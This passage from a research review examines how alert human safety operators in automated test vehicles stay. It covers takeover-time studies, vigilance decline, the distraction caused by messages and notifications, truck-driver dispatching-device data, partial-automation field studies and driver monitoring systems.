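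Reminders largely kept drivers watching the road, and in the second experiment nobody looked away for more than eight seconds. But across the second and third experiments, 21 of 76 drivers still hit an object that the car did not brake for. Most of those who crashed said they had trusted the car to deal with the object or had realized too late that it wouldn't. The drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 among those who avoided the object.

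Having their hands on the wheel showed no sign of helping them either. In the third experiment, nine of the 30 drivers who were reminded to hold the wheel crashed, as did seven of the 30 who were not. The groups were too small to show that the reminders made things worse. Uber's rule that operators hover their hands over the wheel could shorten the movement once an operator had decided to act, but this experiment suggests that drivers often take too long to decide.

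Victor and colleagues summarize the 21 crashes as happening with the drivers' "eyes on the conflict object." In the third experiment, most of the drivers who crashed had not looked away at any point in the last few seconds, but 38 percent had, compared with 7 percent of those who didn't crash.

The setting may also have encouraged participants to wait. Some said that hitting the object in a controlled test probably wouldn't have been dangerous. Few people would reason that way about a pedestrian, but test operators have to make a similar judgment about whether the car will respond.

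### How researchers measure takeover time

When operators do act, experimenters measure how long they take. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) count pressing a button to take control as a response, as well as steering or braking. Many experimenters set a threshold for steering or braking, such as turning the wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal 10 percent of the way.

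Measured takeover time depends on which action marks its end. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, chooses the first conscious steering or braking input over the moment the driver's hands return to the wheel. Returning the hands to the wheel is partly a reflex and takes about the same time in different situations. An operator whose hands hover near the wheel has almost completed that movement before anything happens, so stopping the measurement there would overstate how prepared the operator is.

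Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, which together reported 520 average takeover times for different conditions. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, but they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which drivers had a 60-second countdown, so they probably did not need most of that time.

The most useful figures come from experiments that compared two conditions directly:

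| Comparison | Change in mean takeover time | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More time available rather than less | 1.35 seconds longer | Statistically significant |
| Second takeover rather than first | 1.00 second shorter | Statistically significant |
| Some warning rather than none | 0.58 seconds shorter | Statistically significant |
| Sound or vibration rather than a visual warning alone | 1.41 seconds shorter | Five or fewer studies |
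| Driver able to anticipate the warning | 0.54 seconds shorter | Five or fewer studies |
| Eyes closed beforehand rather than alert | 1.19 seconds longer | Five or fewer studies |

Extra time helps drivers, but they take over more slowly when they have it because they use some of it to check their mirrors and settle into position. Average takeover times were 3.95 seconds in less urgent situations and 2.25 seconds in urgent ones, where a collision was usually eight seconds away or less. A short takeover time can be a bad sign, since several experiments found that drivers with little time braked or steered violently.

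For the same reason, a company cannot judge its operators by takeover time alone. An operator who takes over in four seconds when ten are available may be driving sensibly, while one who takes over in one second may have noticed the hazard late and swerved.

Warnings can also come too early. Liang and colleagues found that outcomes improve when drivers have somewhat more time than they need, but worsen when the warning comes far too early, partly because drivers may dismiss it as a false alarm. Earlier reviewers suggested that a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds, or that ten seconds is adequate. Zhang and colleagues declined to recommend a safe figure based on their averages. Uber's alert in Tempe gave a fifth of a second, far less than either suggested figure.

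### The slow tail

Average takeover time can be a badly misleading guide to how much time drivers need. Takeover times are skewed to the right, with most people responding fairly quickly and a minority taking much longer. A few very slow responses can matter more for crashes than all the responses in the middle of the distribution.

An experiment by Körber and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues tabulated, gives realistic numbers. Young drivers with no other task, in medium traffic and an urgent situation, took 3.32 seconds on average to respond to an audible warning, with a standard deviation of 1.44 seconds. Suppose, for illustration, that the times follow a lognormal distribution, a common right-skewed curve. Then:

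- half the drivers take over within about 3.0 seconds;
- one in 20 needs more than about 6.0 seconds.

At 45 mph, the average driver travels about 220 feet before responding, and the slowest one in 20 travel nearly 400 feet or more. About two in five drivers take longer than the average of 3.32 seconds on this curve, so a system that allowed only the average time would give them too little.

Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied much more between drivers in conditions with longer average times (a correlation of 0.82). Anything that slows the typical driver therefore tends to slow the slowest drivers even more. Experimenters also left out participants who never reacted, so the published averages are too favorable and don't account for operators who have fallen asleep.

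### Failures without a warning

Most takeover experiments begin with a warning, and only 34 of the 520 averages came from conditions without one. But a test operator is there largely for silent failures, in which the software makes a mistake without any sign. The operator must notice the hazard, realize that the car will not deal with it, and then brake or steer, whereas a warning removes most of the first two steps.

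Direct comparisons show that warnings speed up takeovers, but the mean takeover time was shorter in conditions without a warning (2.40 seconds) than in conditions with one (2.75 seconds). This is probably because experiments without warnings more often involved partial automation, with drivers who were already supposed to be watching.

Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model that separates such effects. It predicts the natural logarithm of the mean takeover time, starting from 1.062 and adding or subtracting an amount for each condition. They did not publish a prediction for somebody in a test operator's position, but their coefficients give one. For partial automation, an urgent hazard, no visual side task, no device in the hand and no other traffic to consider:

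- without a warning: 1.062 − 0.466 = 0.596, or about 1.8 seconds;
- with an audible warning: 0.596 − 0.213 = 0.383, or about 1.5 seconds.

Without a warning, drivers take about a third of a second longer to respond, during which a car at 45 mph travels some 23 feet. This estimate is almost certainly too optimistic for a real silent failure, because the model describes people who responded, usually to an event that an experimenter had made hard to miss. In the second Volvo experiment, the car drifted into the next lane without a warning and stayed out of its own lane for 8 to 18 seconds unless the driver steered it back. Six of the 16 drivers never steered it back.

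Recent simulator work also suggests that drivers can keep looking at the road and still respond late. Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, tracked the eyes of 34 people who had no side task. The share of time they spent looking through the windshield did not differ reliably between automated and manual driving.

In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers supervising partial automation made their first relevant maneuver significantly later than when they drove themselves, and came closer to a collision. The researchers found only one isolated difference in how soon drivers first looked at a hazard, and warned that it might be due to chance. So the delay seems to come mostly after drivers see the hazard, which fits what the Volvo drivers said about waiting for the car to act.

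In Cai and colleagues' simulator, a tablet showed the state of the automation and displayed takeover requests. The share of time drivers spent looking at the tablet was about five times as high during takeovers as during automated driving, while the share spent looking outside was about a third lower. The exact ratios are uncertain because the paper's written account of the tablet and speedometer results partly contradicts its figures. Still, a takeover request on a screen can be expected to draw operators' eyes away from the road when they most need to see it, and a spoken warning avoids this.

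### Conversation as a remedy for fatigue

Talking to the operator might help if boredom is part of the problem. *Small Talk, Big Impact* (Cockram, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 40 people in an automated Renault on a closed track. Participants first watched videos for half an hour, during which they were asked three times to take over. They then sat through seven nearly identical three-minute laps with nothing to do. On the sixth lap, 25 of them had a two-minute spoken conversation with an AI agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4, which asked questions such as what they could see around them and whether they had spotted any wildlife. The other 15 had no conversation.

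Participants rated their sleepiness from 1 to 9. The average rose from 3.15 before the drive to 4.29 by the fifth lap. After the conversation, the group that had talked was less sleepy than before and significantly less sleepy than the other group. However, some people kept yawning and blinking slowly, and one called the conversation alerting but "really boring."

This is decent evidence that a short talk makes people feel more awake for a few minutes, but weaker evidence about safety. The ratings came soon after a single conversation, so they don't show how long the benefit lasts or whether later conversations would work as well. The car asked everyone to take over on the last lap, but the researchers did not report how well the participants did. They cite an earlier simulator study by Mahajan and colleagues in which drivers with a voice agent were 39 percent more likely to take over successfully.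 That result is encouraging, but the drivers were in no real danger.

The topic of conversation probably matters as much as the conversation itself. The agent's questions directed people's attention outside the car, but a dispatcher's question about tomorrow's schedule would draw it away from the road. Even with the agent's questions, some participants felt the conversation made it harder to focus on the road. One reached for the steering wheel when the agent first spoke, apparently mistaking its speech for a takeover request. An employer that talks to operators by radio would need to make its calls sound nothing like the car's warnings.

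A second operator can provide the same stimulation and can stop talking when the traffic gets complicated. Cockram and colleagues describe an experiment by Bier and colleagues in which a co-driver and a trivia game each delayed fatigue. When Uber removed its second operators, it may therefore have removed a source of alertness as well as a second observer.

### Trained operators on long shifts

Nearly all the takeover studies used simulators, where a slow reaction can't hurt anyone. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this lack of danger makes people slower, and they trust the direction of the effects more than the exact times. Average takeover times in real cars do tend to be shorter. On a test track the motion is real, but participants know that the event is planned and that someone on the research team can usually intervene.

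Volunteers also differ from test operators. Many were students, and Volvo excluded anyone who worked as a test driver. Operators have practiced taking over, they expect the software to fail, and they can lose their jobs for not watching. The experiments suggest that practice and expectation each save perhaps half a second to a second, but some of that gain came from repeating the same scenario, and a test operator cannot rehearse every way the software might fail. Complacency also affects experts, and a half-hour class on the car's limits did not prevent the Volvo crashes.

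The largest gap is the short length of the experiments. The vigilance and Volvo drives lasted 30 to 40 minutes and the conversation study less than an hour, but an operator may spend most of a working day in the car, so extending the results to a full shift is guesswork. In the follow-up by Greenlee's team, detection got worse early and then leveled off, so a straight-line projection from the first 20 minutes would exaggerate the later decline. But 40 minutes of data can't show whether performance stays level through a sixth hour or a night shift.

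Simulated drives may also mislead in the other direction. *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving* cautioned that the changes it found within ten minutes might take longer to appear in a real vehicle. In *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, a comparison with carefully matched manual driving suggested that automation may cause less fatigue than some earlier work had implied.

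Hazards were also far more common in the laboratory. Participants in the follow-up met 32 or 64 dangerous cars in 40 minutes, while a test operator may go for days without a failure that would cause a crash. Since people detect rare failures less well than common ones, the experiments probably overestimate how well operators detect failures. Companies that film their operators and log every takeover could answer some of these questions by comparing the first hour of a shift with the last.

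## Experiments on reading and answering messages while supervising

In most of the vigilance experiments, people only watched the road. Other researchers have given drivers a phone or laptop, let the car drive for a while and then asked them to take over. These experiments come closest to showing how an employer's message affects a test operator.

Nearly all of these experiments imitate Level 3 automation, in which drivers may look away until the car alerts them to take over. This greatly limits how well the results apply to test operators, who are not allowed to look away and often get no warning. The experiments measure how long people take to stop reading or answering a message after an alert, but not how long a failure that triggers no alert would go unnoticed while they read.

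DGUV, the association of Germany's statutory accident insurers, published a report on a meta-analysis and a simulator study in which drivers planned a route while the car drove. Side tasks made takeovers less safe, especially when drivers had to notice for themselves that they needed to take over.

### Taking over in the middle of a message

Ch, Fortier and colleagues (2024), in *Text a Bit Longer or Drive Now?*, ran two simulator experiments with 24 people each, mostly students. The car drove itself at 65 mph along a straight highway behind one other vehicle. Participants held a phone in front of the steering wheel and texted for a minute. They then heard a spoken warning either 10 or 30 seconds before the automation switched off.

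In the first experiment, participants answered questions by text. In the second, they played a guessing game over Skype, typing yes-or-no questions to work out which animal or vegetable the other person had in mind. The researchers tracked participants' eyes and sorted the takeovers by whether the driver looked up and then went back to the phone before taking control. The times below are averages across both lengths of warning.

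| Task and behavior | From warning to first look at the road | From warning to taking control |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, did not go back to the phone | 7.3 seconds | 8.0 seconds |
| Questions, went back to the phone | 1.4 seconds | 11.9 seconds |
| Guessing game, did not go back to the phone | 10.2 seconds | 11.8 seconds |
| Guessing game, went back to the phone | 3.4 seconds | 13.3 seconds |

Drivers who did not go back to the phone mostly kept their eyes on it for several seconds after the warning, so they were not necessarily the more careful ones. In the first experiment, these drivers took control less than a second after first looking at the road. A car at 65 mph travels nearly 700 feet in 7.3 seconds.

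Participants knew how much time they had, so using some of it to finish a text was not reckless. Going back to the phone made no significant difference to how steadily they drove afterwards. But Ch and colleagues point out that a straight road with almost no traffic may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

Shi and Bengler (2022), in *Non-driving related tasks' effects on takeover and manual driving behavior*, used a real car on a German test track. A driver hidden behind tinted glass in the back simulated the automation, and none of the 36 participants guessed this. Each participant spent about 15 minutes on each of three tasks: reading a text and typing a summary on a laptop, watching a documentary, and playing Tetris on a tablet. A tone and a dashboard icon then signaled them to take over.

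After reading and typing, participants took 6.8 seconds on average to press the button that gave them control, with times ranging from 3.1 to 14.6 seconds. Those who drove in the dark took 1.9 seconds longer than those who drove in daylight. However, the overall effect of darkness fell just short of statistical significance, and the evening group may have been slower because they were tired after work.

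After the last takeover, the vehicle ahead swerved to reveal a balloon car in the lane. One participant would have hit it if the hidden driver had not intervened. Shi and Bengler also had usable video of 28 participants, 13 of whom did something worrying after at least one takeover, such as adjusting the seat, switching off the interior light, or changing lanes without looking at the lane they were entering.

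Takeover time alone can make a poor takeover look good. One student was typing when the tone sounded, and put the laptop away and took control in 6.2 seconds, faster than average. The student then found that the gas pedal was out of reach, and pulled the seat forward with one hand while steering around the balloon car with the other. The student never checked a side mirror.

Neither team tested drivers who had no task, so their figures do not show how much of the delay came from the task. *The Identification of Non-Driving Activities with Associated Implication on the Take-Over Process* describes an experiment that included such drivers. The car drifted about five feet off course before it warned the driver. Drivers without a task had their hands on the wheel after about 1.3 seconds, compared with 1.9 to 2.6 seconds for drivers doing one of four activities. Those without a task got the car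 back to a safe position in 4.2 seconds, while those who had been reading news took 5.0 seconds.

In *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested participants in a simulator at about 62 mph, warning them five seconds before the car needed a driver. Participants reacted about as quickly after reading news and sending WeChat messages as after watching entertaining videos and answering questions about them. Everyone had a distracting task, and the researchers could use data from only 27 of the 42 participants, so the result does not show that messaging is harmless.

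### The steps in answering one message

An operator who answers a message has to notice the alert, decide whether to look, read, compose a reply, look back at the road and work out what the traffic is now doing. Researchers have measured the effect of the alert and how operators look back at the road fairly well, but they know much less about the other steps.

A notification can distract people who never open it. In *The Attentional Cost of Receiving a Cell Phone Notification*, Stothart, Mitchum and Yehnert (2015) gave people a demanding computer task in two parts. During the second part, they sent automated calls or texts to some participants' own phones without revealing that the experimenters had sent them.

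Everyone became more likely to make mistakes in the second part, but the increase was more than three times greater among people who received notifications, according to Medical Xpress' *Cell phone notifications may be driving you to distraction* (2015). This compares increases, so it does not mean that they made three times as many mistakes. Stothart and colleagues also judged the effect comparable to that of actually using a phone. That comparison is rough because it relies on other teams' experiments, and nobody in Stothart's experiment was driving.

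A more recent experiment, reported in *Attention hijacked* by Fournier, Fournel and colleagues, measured how long the effect lasts. Participants named the color in which a word appeared while ignoring the word's meaning, and notifications popped up on the same screen. For about seven seconds after each notification, participants still responded, but more slowly. A car at 45 mph travels about 460 feet in that time.

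Dolan (2026) reports in *New psychology research reveals the cognitive cost of smartphone notifications* that the slowdown was greatest among students who believed the notifications came from their own phones, and that it grew with how much they wanted to check the message. A message from a manager is presumably hard to ignore for the same reason. But the students mostly found their notifications pleasant, so the experiment provides little evidence about messages that people dread.

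The sound of the alert may matter too, although the evidence conflicts. Upshaw, Stevens and colleagues (2022), in *The hidden cost of a smartphone*, found that people responded more slowly after hearing a smartphone notification than after a control sound. Johnson, Mahoney and Halvorson (2020), in *Cell Phones Notifications Are Less Distracting Than a Buzzer*, found the opposite when the other sound was a buzzer, perhaps because a buzzer is more unpleasant. Their study was presented as a conference poster, and they also found that people did worse with a phone merely lying on the table.

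Experimenters usually tell participants to do a task, so their studies don't show how people decide whether to do it. *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) came closer by letting 32 people in a simulator choose among several tasks and switch between them. When free to choose, participants looked at traffic a median of zero times in the 20 seconds before the warning, compared with once when the researchers assigned a single task. They also felt less ready to take over, with a median rating of 52 out of 100 instead of 62, but trusted the automation more. An operator who has a message, a map and a fault log to deal with may therefore look at the road less than single-task experiments suggest.

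**Reading and composing.** The first experiment by Ch's team used three kinds of text conversation. Participants either read a short news article and answered questions about it, recalled something such as their first boss's last name, or composed directions to a local restaurant. The kind of conversation had no significant effect on how quickly they took over. But all three required typing, so the experiment does not show whether an operator who only reads a message is safer than one who also replies. An employer would want to know this before sending messages that need no answer.

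The eye-tracking figures in the table measure the return of the eyes to the road after a warning. An operator whose car gives no warning looks up only after finishing the message or when uneasy about how long it is taking. The time spent reading and composing therefore matters much more for that operator than it did for participants who knew that a voice would alert them.

Drivers can have their hands on the wheel before they understand the traffic situation. In *Is Take-over Time All That Matters?* (2016), by Zeeb and colleagues, drivers wrote an email or did other everyday tasks while the car drove. According to Ch's team, the tasks did not delay the takeover but made drivers worse at keeping their place in the lane. Ch's team also cites earlier work in which drivers needed up to 40 seconds after a takeover to steady the car.

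Even a short interruption can make people lose their place in a task. In an experiment by the psychologist Erik Altmann, described in Medical Xpress' *Study: Brief interruptions spawn errors* (2013), 300 people followed a fixed sequence of steps on a computer. Interruptions of about three seconds doubled their error rate. An operator who is interrupted while checking whether the software has detected a cyclist may similarly forget to finish checking, although supervising a car is not a fixed sequence of steps.

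Takeover experiments leave out the most common case, in which the operator reads a message and looks up while the car keeps driving itself. After each message, the operator still needs a few seconds to work out what has changed. If a hazard appears in that time, the operator is looking at the road but does not yet know what is happening on it.

### Speaking instead of typing

There is good evidence that spoken messages are safer in one respect, which is that they leave the driver's hands free. In Zhang and colleagues' review of 129 studies, drivers took over much later when they had been holding a device, while hands-free tasks had only a small effect. Bernhard Wandtner similarly concluded, in a doctoral thesis based on four simulator studies, that tasks occupying both eyes and hands were especially harmful to takeovers.

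Mounting the device on the dashboard frees the operator's hands, but the operator still has to look away from the road to read it. Cai and colleagues found that participants took prolonged looks at a mounted tablet during automated driving, even though they had no side task and the tablet was there to inform them about the drive.

Other experiments suggest that a task's mental demands matter more than its physical or visual ones. In a study reviewed by Ch's team, Lee and colleagues compared ten realistic tasks and found that mental load affected how well drivers controlled the car during the takeover, but physical and visual demands had no significant effect. Kaye and colleagues found no significant difference between using a handheld device and doing a hands-free memory exercise.

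These findings conflict less than they seem to. Drivers holding a phone need time to put it down, which lengthens the takeover, and mental load can make drivers drive worse once they have control. Both effects matter to a test operator. It also matters whether the operator sees a hazard when no warning sounds, which neither group of experiments mainly measured. Speech has a clear advantage for seeing hazards because the operator can listen while watching the road.

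How much attention a spoken message takes should therefore depend on its content. "Skip the next loop" takes little thought, while "Why did the car brake so hard on the last lap?" makes the operator think back over several minutes. Earlier work by Iqbal and colleagues found that recalling information interfered with driving mainly when the driving was complicated.

A ringing phone is also harder to ignore than a text. In an experiment by Stothart's team, people who received calls did worse than people who received texts, even though nobody answered either. A hands-free call may therefore disturb operators more at first than an unread text, even if they can take the call without looking. A radio channel or a colleague in the passenger seat avoids the ringing.

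### Pressure to reply

In their second experiment, Ch and colleagues told participants before each drive to put either driving or texting first. This is a mild version of the pressure that an employer can apply. The researchers then fitted a logistic model, in which a score *x* corresponds to a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)). With a 10-second warning and driving first, the score for going back to the phone after looking up was −2.99, or about 5 percent. Telling people to put texting first raised it by 1.63:

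−2.99 + 1.63 = −1.36, or about 20 percent.

The same calculation for all four conditions gives these estimates for a typical participant:

| Instruction | 10-second warning | 30-second warning |
|---|---|---|
| Put driving first | 5% | 46% |
| Put texting first | 20% | 44% |

When drivers had plenty of time, nearly half went back to the phone whatever the researchers had told them, but the instruction made a large difference when time was short. This is worrying for test operators, because an operator who looks up to find the car heading for someone has much less than ten seconds to react.

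The instruction did not significantly change how long participants took to take control, but those who had put texting first kept a less steady speed afterwards. So there is fairly good evidence that pressure changes where people look, but weaker evidence that it makes them take control late.

Participants also felt some pressure from the task itself. They were more likely to finish guessing an item before taking over if they had already asked three or more questions about it when the warning came. They could have stopped and resumed the game at the next opportunity without losing anything. An operator halfway through a reply may feel the same urge to finish, and a waiting supervisor may add to the pressure.

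Participants in this experiment were under less pressure than some operators may face at work. The researchers gave only a spoken instruction, with no reward for obeying it or penalty for ignoring it, whereas Vasquez's lawyers alleged that Uber reprimanded operators who were slow to answer Slack. Ch and colleagues, Shi and Bengler, and Wan and colleagues all tested volunteers rather than test operators, and the messages did not come from anyone who could fire them. A manager's message would probably have a larger effect, but these experiments give no way to estimate how much larger.

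Hospital records offer some evidence about the effects of employer-provided phones. Researchers compared the phone records of 257 nurses in a pediatric intensive care unit with 238,540 attempts to give medication. The nurses made errors in 3.1 percent of attempts when no call had come in during the previous ten minutes and 3.7 percent when one had, according to *Calls interrupting pediatric ICU nurses can lead to medication errors, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Incoming texts were not associated with errors.

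According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, the researchers speculated that texts did no harm because nurses did not have to respond immediately or because they were used to texts. The study was not an experiment, and a busy shift could produce both more calls and more errors. But if texts were safer than calls because replies could wait, an employer who insists on quick replies removes that advantage.

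People can manage a task fairly sensibly when they control its timing. In the first of Wandtner's studies, drivers avoided starting a task shortly before a takeover they could predict. A test operator can likewise leave a phone alone when approaching a busy junction. But this works only for dangers the operator can predict, which usually excludes software failures. Choosing a safe moment is also harder if someone else decides when the message arrives and how soon it needs an answer.

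Putting off a reply can also distract an operator. Stothart and colleagues note that remembering to do something later can disrupt what a person is doing now. An operator who hears an alert and decides to answer at the depot keeps watching the road, but may still be wondering what the message is about. Stothart and colleagues advised drivers to mute their phones and put them out of sight. An employer can do better by holding the message until the car is parked, so that the operator has nothing to hear or remember.

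### Light tasks as a remedy for boredom

Some researchers would object that an operator with nothing to do gets sleepy and that a little activity helps, and there is evidence for this. Shi and Bengler reviewed earlier experiments and found that drivers who did nothing during automated driving became more tired and more likely to fall asleep, while an engaging task slowed the onset of fatigue. Cockram's volunteers also felt less sleepy after a two-minute conversation.

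Monotonous tasks made drivers more tired than engaging ones did, and Shi and Bengler conclude that a task helps only if its demands match what the person can handle. In their own experiment, participants took control about a second sooner after playing Tetris than after reading and typing. They attribute this to Tetris resembling driving much more than reading and typing do, since Tetris and driving both involve watching things move and reacting at the right moment.

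Researchers have not settled whether these benefits outweigh the costs. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* (2025) says that the effect of side tasks on takeover time is still controversial, and that some tasks cause fatigue while others counteract it.

The argument has a serious weakness when applied to test operators. Most of the evidence concerns Level 3 drivers, who only have to stay awake enough to respond to an alarm, which they can do while playing a game. A test operator has to notice the problem without an alarm, and being awake does not help much if the operator is looking at a phone. The phone competes for attention, as the manual tasks did in the 1993 cockpit experiment.

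Work messages are also a poor way to keep operators alert, because their timing doesn't depend on how drowsy the operator is. An operator might receive none during a dull hour on an empty road and then three while the car is turning left across traffic. Fatigue is a good reason for shorter shifts and more breaks. If an employer wants to give operators an extra task between breaks, describing aloud what the car is about to do is probably a better choice, because it requires watching the road.

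## What observation on public roads shows about drivers' attention

Naturalistic studies use cameras and sensors to record ordinary driving for weeks. They show how drivers behave when nobody has set them a task, but they are much worse than experiments at establishing cause and effect.

### Truck drivers and dispatching devices

The best observational evidence about work messages comes from trucks without automation. *Driver Distraction in Commercial Vehicle Operations* (Olson, Hanowski and colleagues, 2009) analyzed about 3 million miles of recordings of 203 truck drivers making ordinary deliveries. Some drivers used a dispatching device with a small keyboard to exchange messages with their trucking company. They often rested it on the steering wheel and typed with one or both hands.

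The Virginia Tech researchers found 4,452 safety-critical events in the recordings, ranging from crashes to unintended drifts out of the lane. They compared what drivers were doing in a six-second window for each event with what drivers were doing at 19,888 randomly chosen moments of uneventful driving.

| Activity | Safety-critical events | Uneventful moments | Odds ratio | Eyes off the road, out of 6 seconds |
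|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texting | 31 | 6 | 23.2 | 4.6 seconds |
| Using a dispatching device | 155 | 72 | 9.9 | 4.1 seconds |
| Dialing a cell phone | 132 | 102 | 5.9 | 3.8 seconds |
| Reading a book, newspaper or paperwork | 98 | 112 | 4.0 | 4.3 seconds |

An odds ratio above 1 means that an activity was more common in the events than in uneventful driving. For texting, the calculation compares the 31 events with texting and the 4,421 without it to the 6 uneventful moments with texting and the 19,882 without it:

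(31 × 19,882) ÷ (6 × 4,421) ≈ 23.2.

Drivers were using a dispatching device in about one in 276 uneventful moments, but in one in 29 events. Texting had the higher odds ratio, but drivers used dispatching devices much more often. Olson and colleagues estimated that dispatching devices accounted for 3.1 percent of all events and texting for 0.7 percent. If these links are causal, the trucking companies' own equipment contributed to more events than texting did.

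Talking looked much safer, with odds ratios of 0.44 for hands-free calls, 0.55 for CB radio and 0.35 for interacting with another person in the truck. These results are encouraging for employers who replace written messages with speech or a second operator, but they don't show that talking prevents crashes, because drivers may choose to talk on easy stretches of road. The researchers also did not measure cognitive distraction. They noted that their results conflicted with those of some simulator studies, possibly because simulators cannot reproduce the choices that drivers make in real traffic.

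### Why the odds ratios need care

This study's odds ratio for texting is better evidence that texting drivers control their trucks badly than that they crash. It does not show that texting makes a crash 23 times as likely, because only 21 of the 4,452 events were crashes, and most of those were minor. Five of the crashes involved deer, and nine involved objects such as construction cones. Another 1,215 events were unintended lane deviations, which are an almost direct result of looking away and often harm nobody.

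The figure for texting is also imprecise, because drivers were texting in only six of the nearly 20,000 uneventful moments. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 9.7 to 55.7. Three more such moments would have lowered the odds ratio to about 15. The figure for dispatching devices is more precise, with an interval from 7.5 to 13.2.

Drivers' choices can bias the results in either direction. If drivers mostly text on empty roads, the odds ratio understates how dangerous texting would be in heavy traffic. If the drivers who text are also careless in other ways, the ratio overstates the danger of texting because it includes some of the risk from their other carelessness. When assessing a rule on texting, the US truck-safety regulator, FMCSA, described the study as limited in scope, although it had paid for it. FMCSA said it did not have enough data to show an explicit link between texting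 and truck crashes, but it considered the study informative about the potential harm.

Automation makes such events harder to use as a measure of attention. A truck driver who looks down for four seconds may drift out of the lane, which alerts the driver and shows up in the data. When software is steering, the car stays in its lane during the same glance, so the driver gets no sign that the glance was risky. Researchers who study automated cars therefore mostly record what drivers do with their eyes and hands.

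### Partial automation over a month

Drivers tend to look away for longer when a car steers itself, although findings differ on how much. *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (2022) reviews a study that compared Tesla's Autopilot with manual driving. With Autopilot on, the average glance was 0.3 seconds longer, and the share of glances longer than two seconds was more than five times as high. A few long glances barely change the average, so comparing averages can miss this increase. Another study in the review found no significant difference in the average length of glances away from the road.

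In a more recent study, *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) followed 29 volunteers near Boston as they got used to partial automation. Each volunteer drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had Pilot Assist, a partial automation system that requires the driver's hands on the wheel. The researchers came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund.

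Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers split the volunteers into three groups. Group A drove before the updates, B between them and C after both. The table shows the percentage of highway driving time each group spent on distracting activities that needed their eyes or hands, such as holding a phone, using the car's screen or eating.

| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
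|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

At first, groups A and B were more careful with Pilot Assist than without it, but they then became much less careful. This looks like complacency developing over a few weeks, but the later figures come from about an hour of driving or less. Group B's 24.7 percent is roughly nine minutes of distraction among at most ten people. The rise was statistically significant in group B but not in group A.

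Throughout the month, drivers in Group C were distracted about a third of the time they used Pilot Assist. This figure rests on far more driving, but the reason it was so high is unclear. Group C had the newest software, and the researchers had chosen people who did a lot of highway driving. They had also stressed the benefits of the automation when introducing it to Group C, while telling the other groups more about its limits. An employer training test operators would want to know whether this difference in introduction affected attention, but the study cannot separate its effect from those of the other differences.

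IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), a summary for the public, says that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it. This is true of the last two weeks of the month, but not of the first two. Over the whole month, when the percentages are weighted by hours driven, distraction in groups A and B was about 11 percent with Pilot Assist, compared with 14 and 12 percent without it. The study is better evidence that drivers become more distracted as they get used to automation than that automation distracts everyone from the start.

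The results for phones are less consistent than those for distraction in general. With Pilot Assist on, the share of time group A spent manipulating a phone rose from 1.3 to 6.3 percent, but group B's share fell from 0.6 percent to zero. Most of group B's later distraction came from activities such as eating and grooming.

### What test fleets record

Companies that test automated cars in California have to report disengagements, in which the automated driving system stops driving and a person takes over. *Autonomous Vehicles: Disengagements, Accidents and Reaction Times* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016) analyzed early reports. Test operators took less than a second on average to take control, much faster than the 2.72-second average across the laboratory studies. Reaction times grew longer as the cars covered more miles, which Dixit and colleagues interpreted as a sign of growing trust.

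Operators probably reacted faster than laboratory volunteers, since they were supposed to be watching and many kept their hands close to the wheel. But the companies measured the times themselves. A reaction time also needs a clear starting point, such as an alert from the car. When an operator notices a hazard and takes over without an alert, the log records when the operator acted but not when the hazard became visible. An operator who brakes half a second after looking up from a phone may appear quick even if the hazard had been in view for four seconds.

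Disengagement reports also leave out hazards that neither the software nor the operator noticed. If the software misses a pedestrian while the operator is reading a message, the pedestrian may step back onto the curb, leaving no disengagement to report. On the lap before the Tempe crash, Vasquez looked down for 26.5 seconds without incident, and a log of takeovers would not have recorded the lapse.

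A fall in disengagements is hard to interpret. The software may have improved, or operators may be watching less closely, possibly because the software has improved. To tell which, a company would have to search its sensor recordings for hazards that should have prompted a response, then check where the operator was looking at the time.

### How driver monitoring estimates attention

Driver monitoring systems can only infer attention from behavior. The oldest common method uses a sensor that detects small turning forces on the steering wheel. Other systems detect the touch of a hand or track the driver's head and eyes with a camera. If the readings suggest inattention, the system usually starts with a visual reminder, then adds sounds or vibration. Some systems eventually slow the car and prevent the driver from switching the automation back on for a while.

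A camera-based system needs a limit on how long a glance away from the road may last. Euro NCAP (2026), the European car-safety rating program, has carmakers declare a limit of between three and four seconds for a single long glance. It also tests whether systems detect repeated short glances that add up and sleep, as indicated by closed eyes. Three seconds is long enough to read a short message, so a system that meets this standard may not respond to an operator who reads one quickly.

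Researchers are trying to estimate drivers' readiness to take over from more than their eyes. In *Driver-Net*, Rezaei and Azarmi (2025) combined images from three cameras that captured the driver's head, hands and posture. Their software classified drivers as ready or not ready with up to 95.8 percent accuracy, but they tested it in a simulator at the University of Leeds, not on the road.

Even that accuracy could produce many false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a test operator is ready 99 percent of the time and that the software is right 95.8 percent of the time whether the operator is ready or not. In 1,000 checks:

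- it correctly flags about 10 of the 10 moments when the operator is not ready;
- it wrongly flags about 42 of the 990 moments when the operator is ready.

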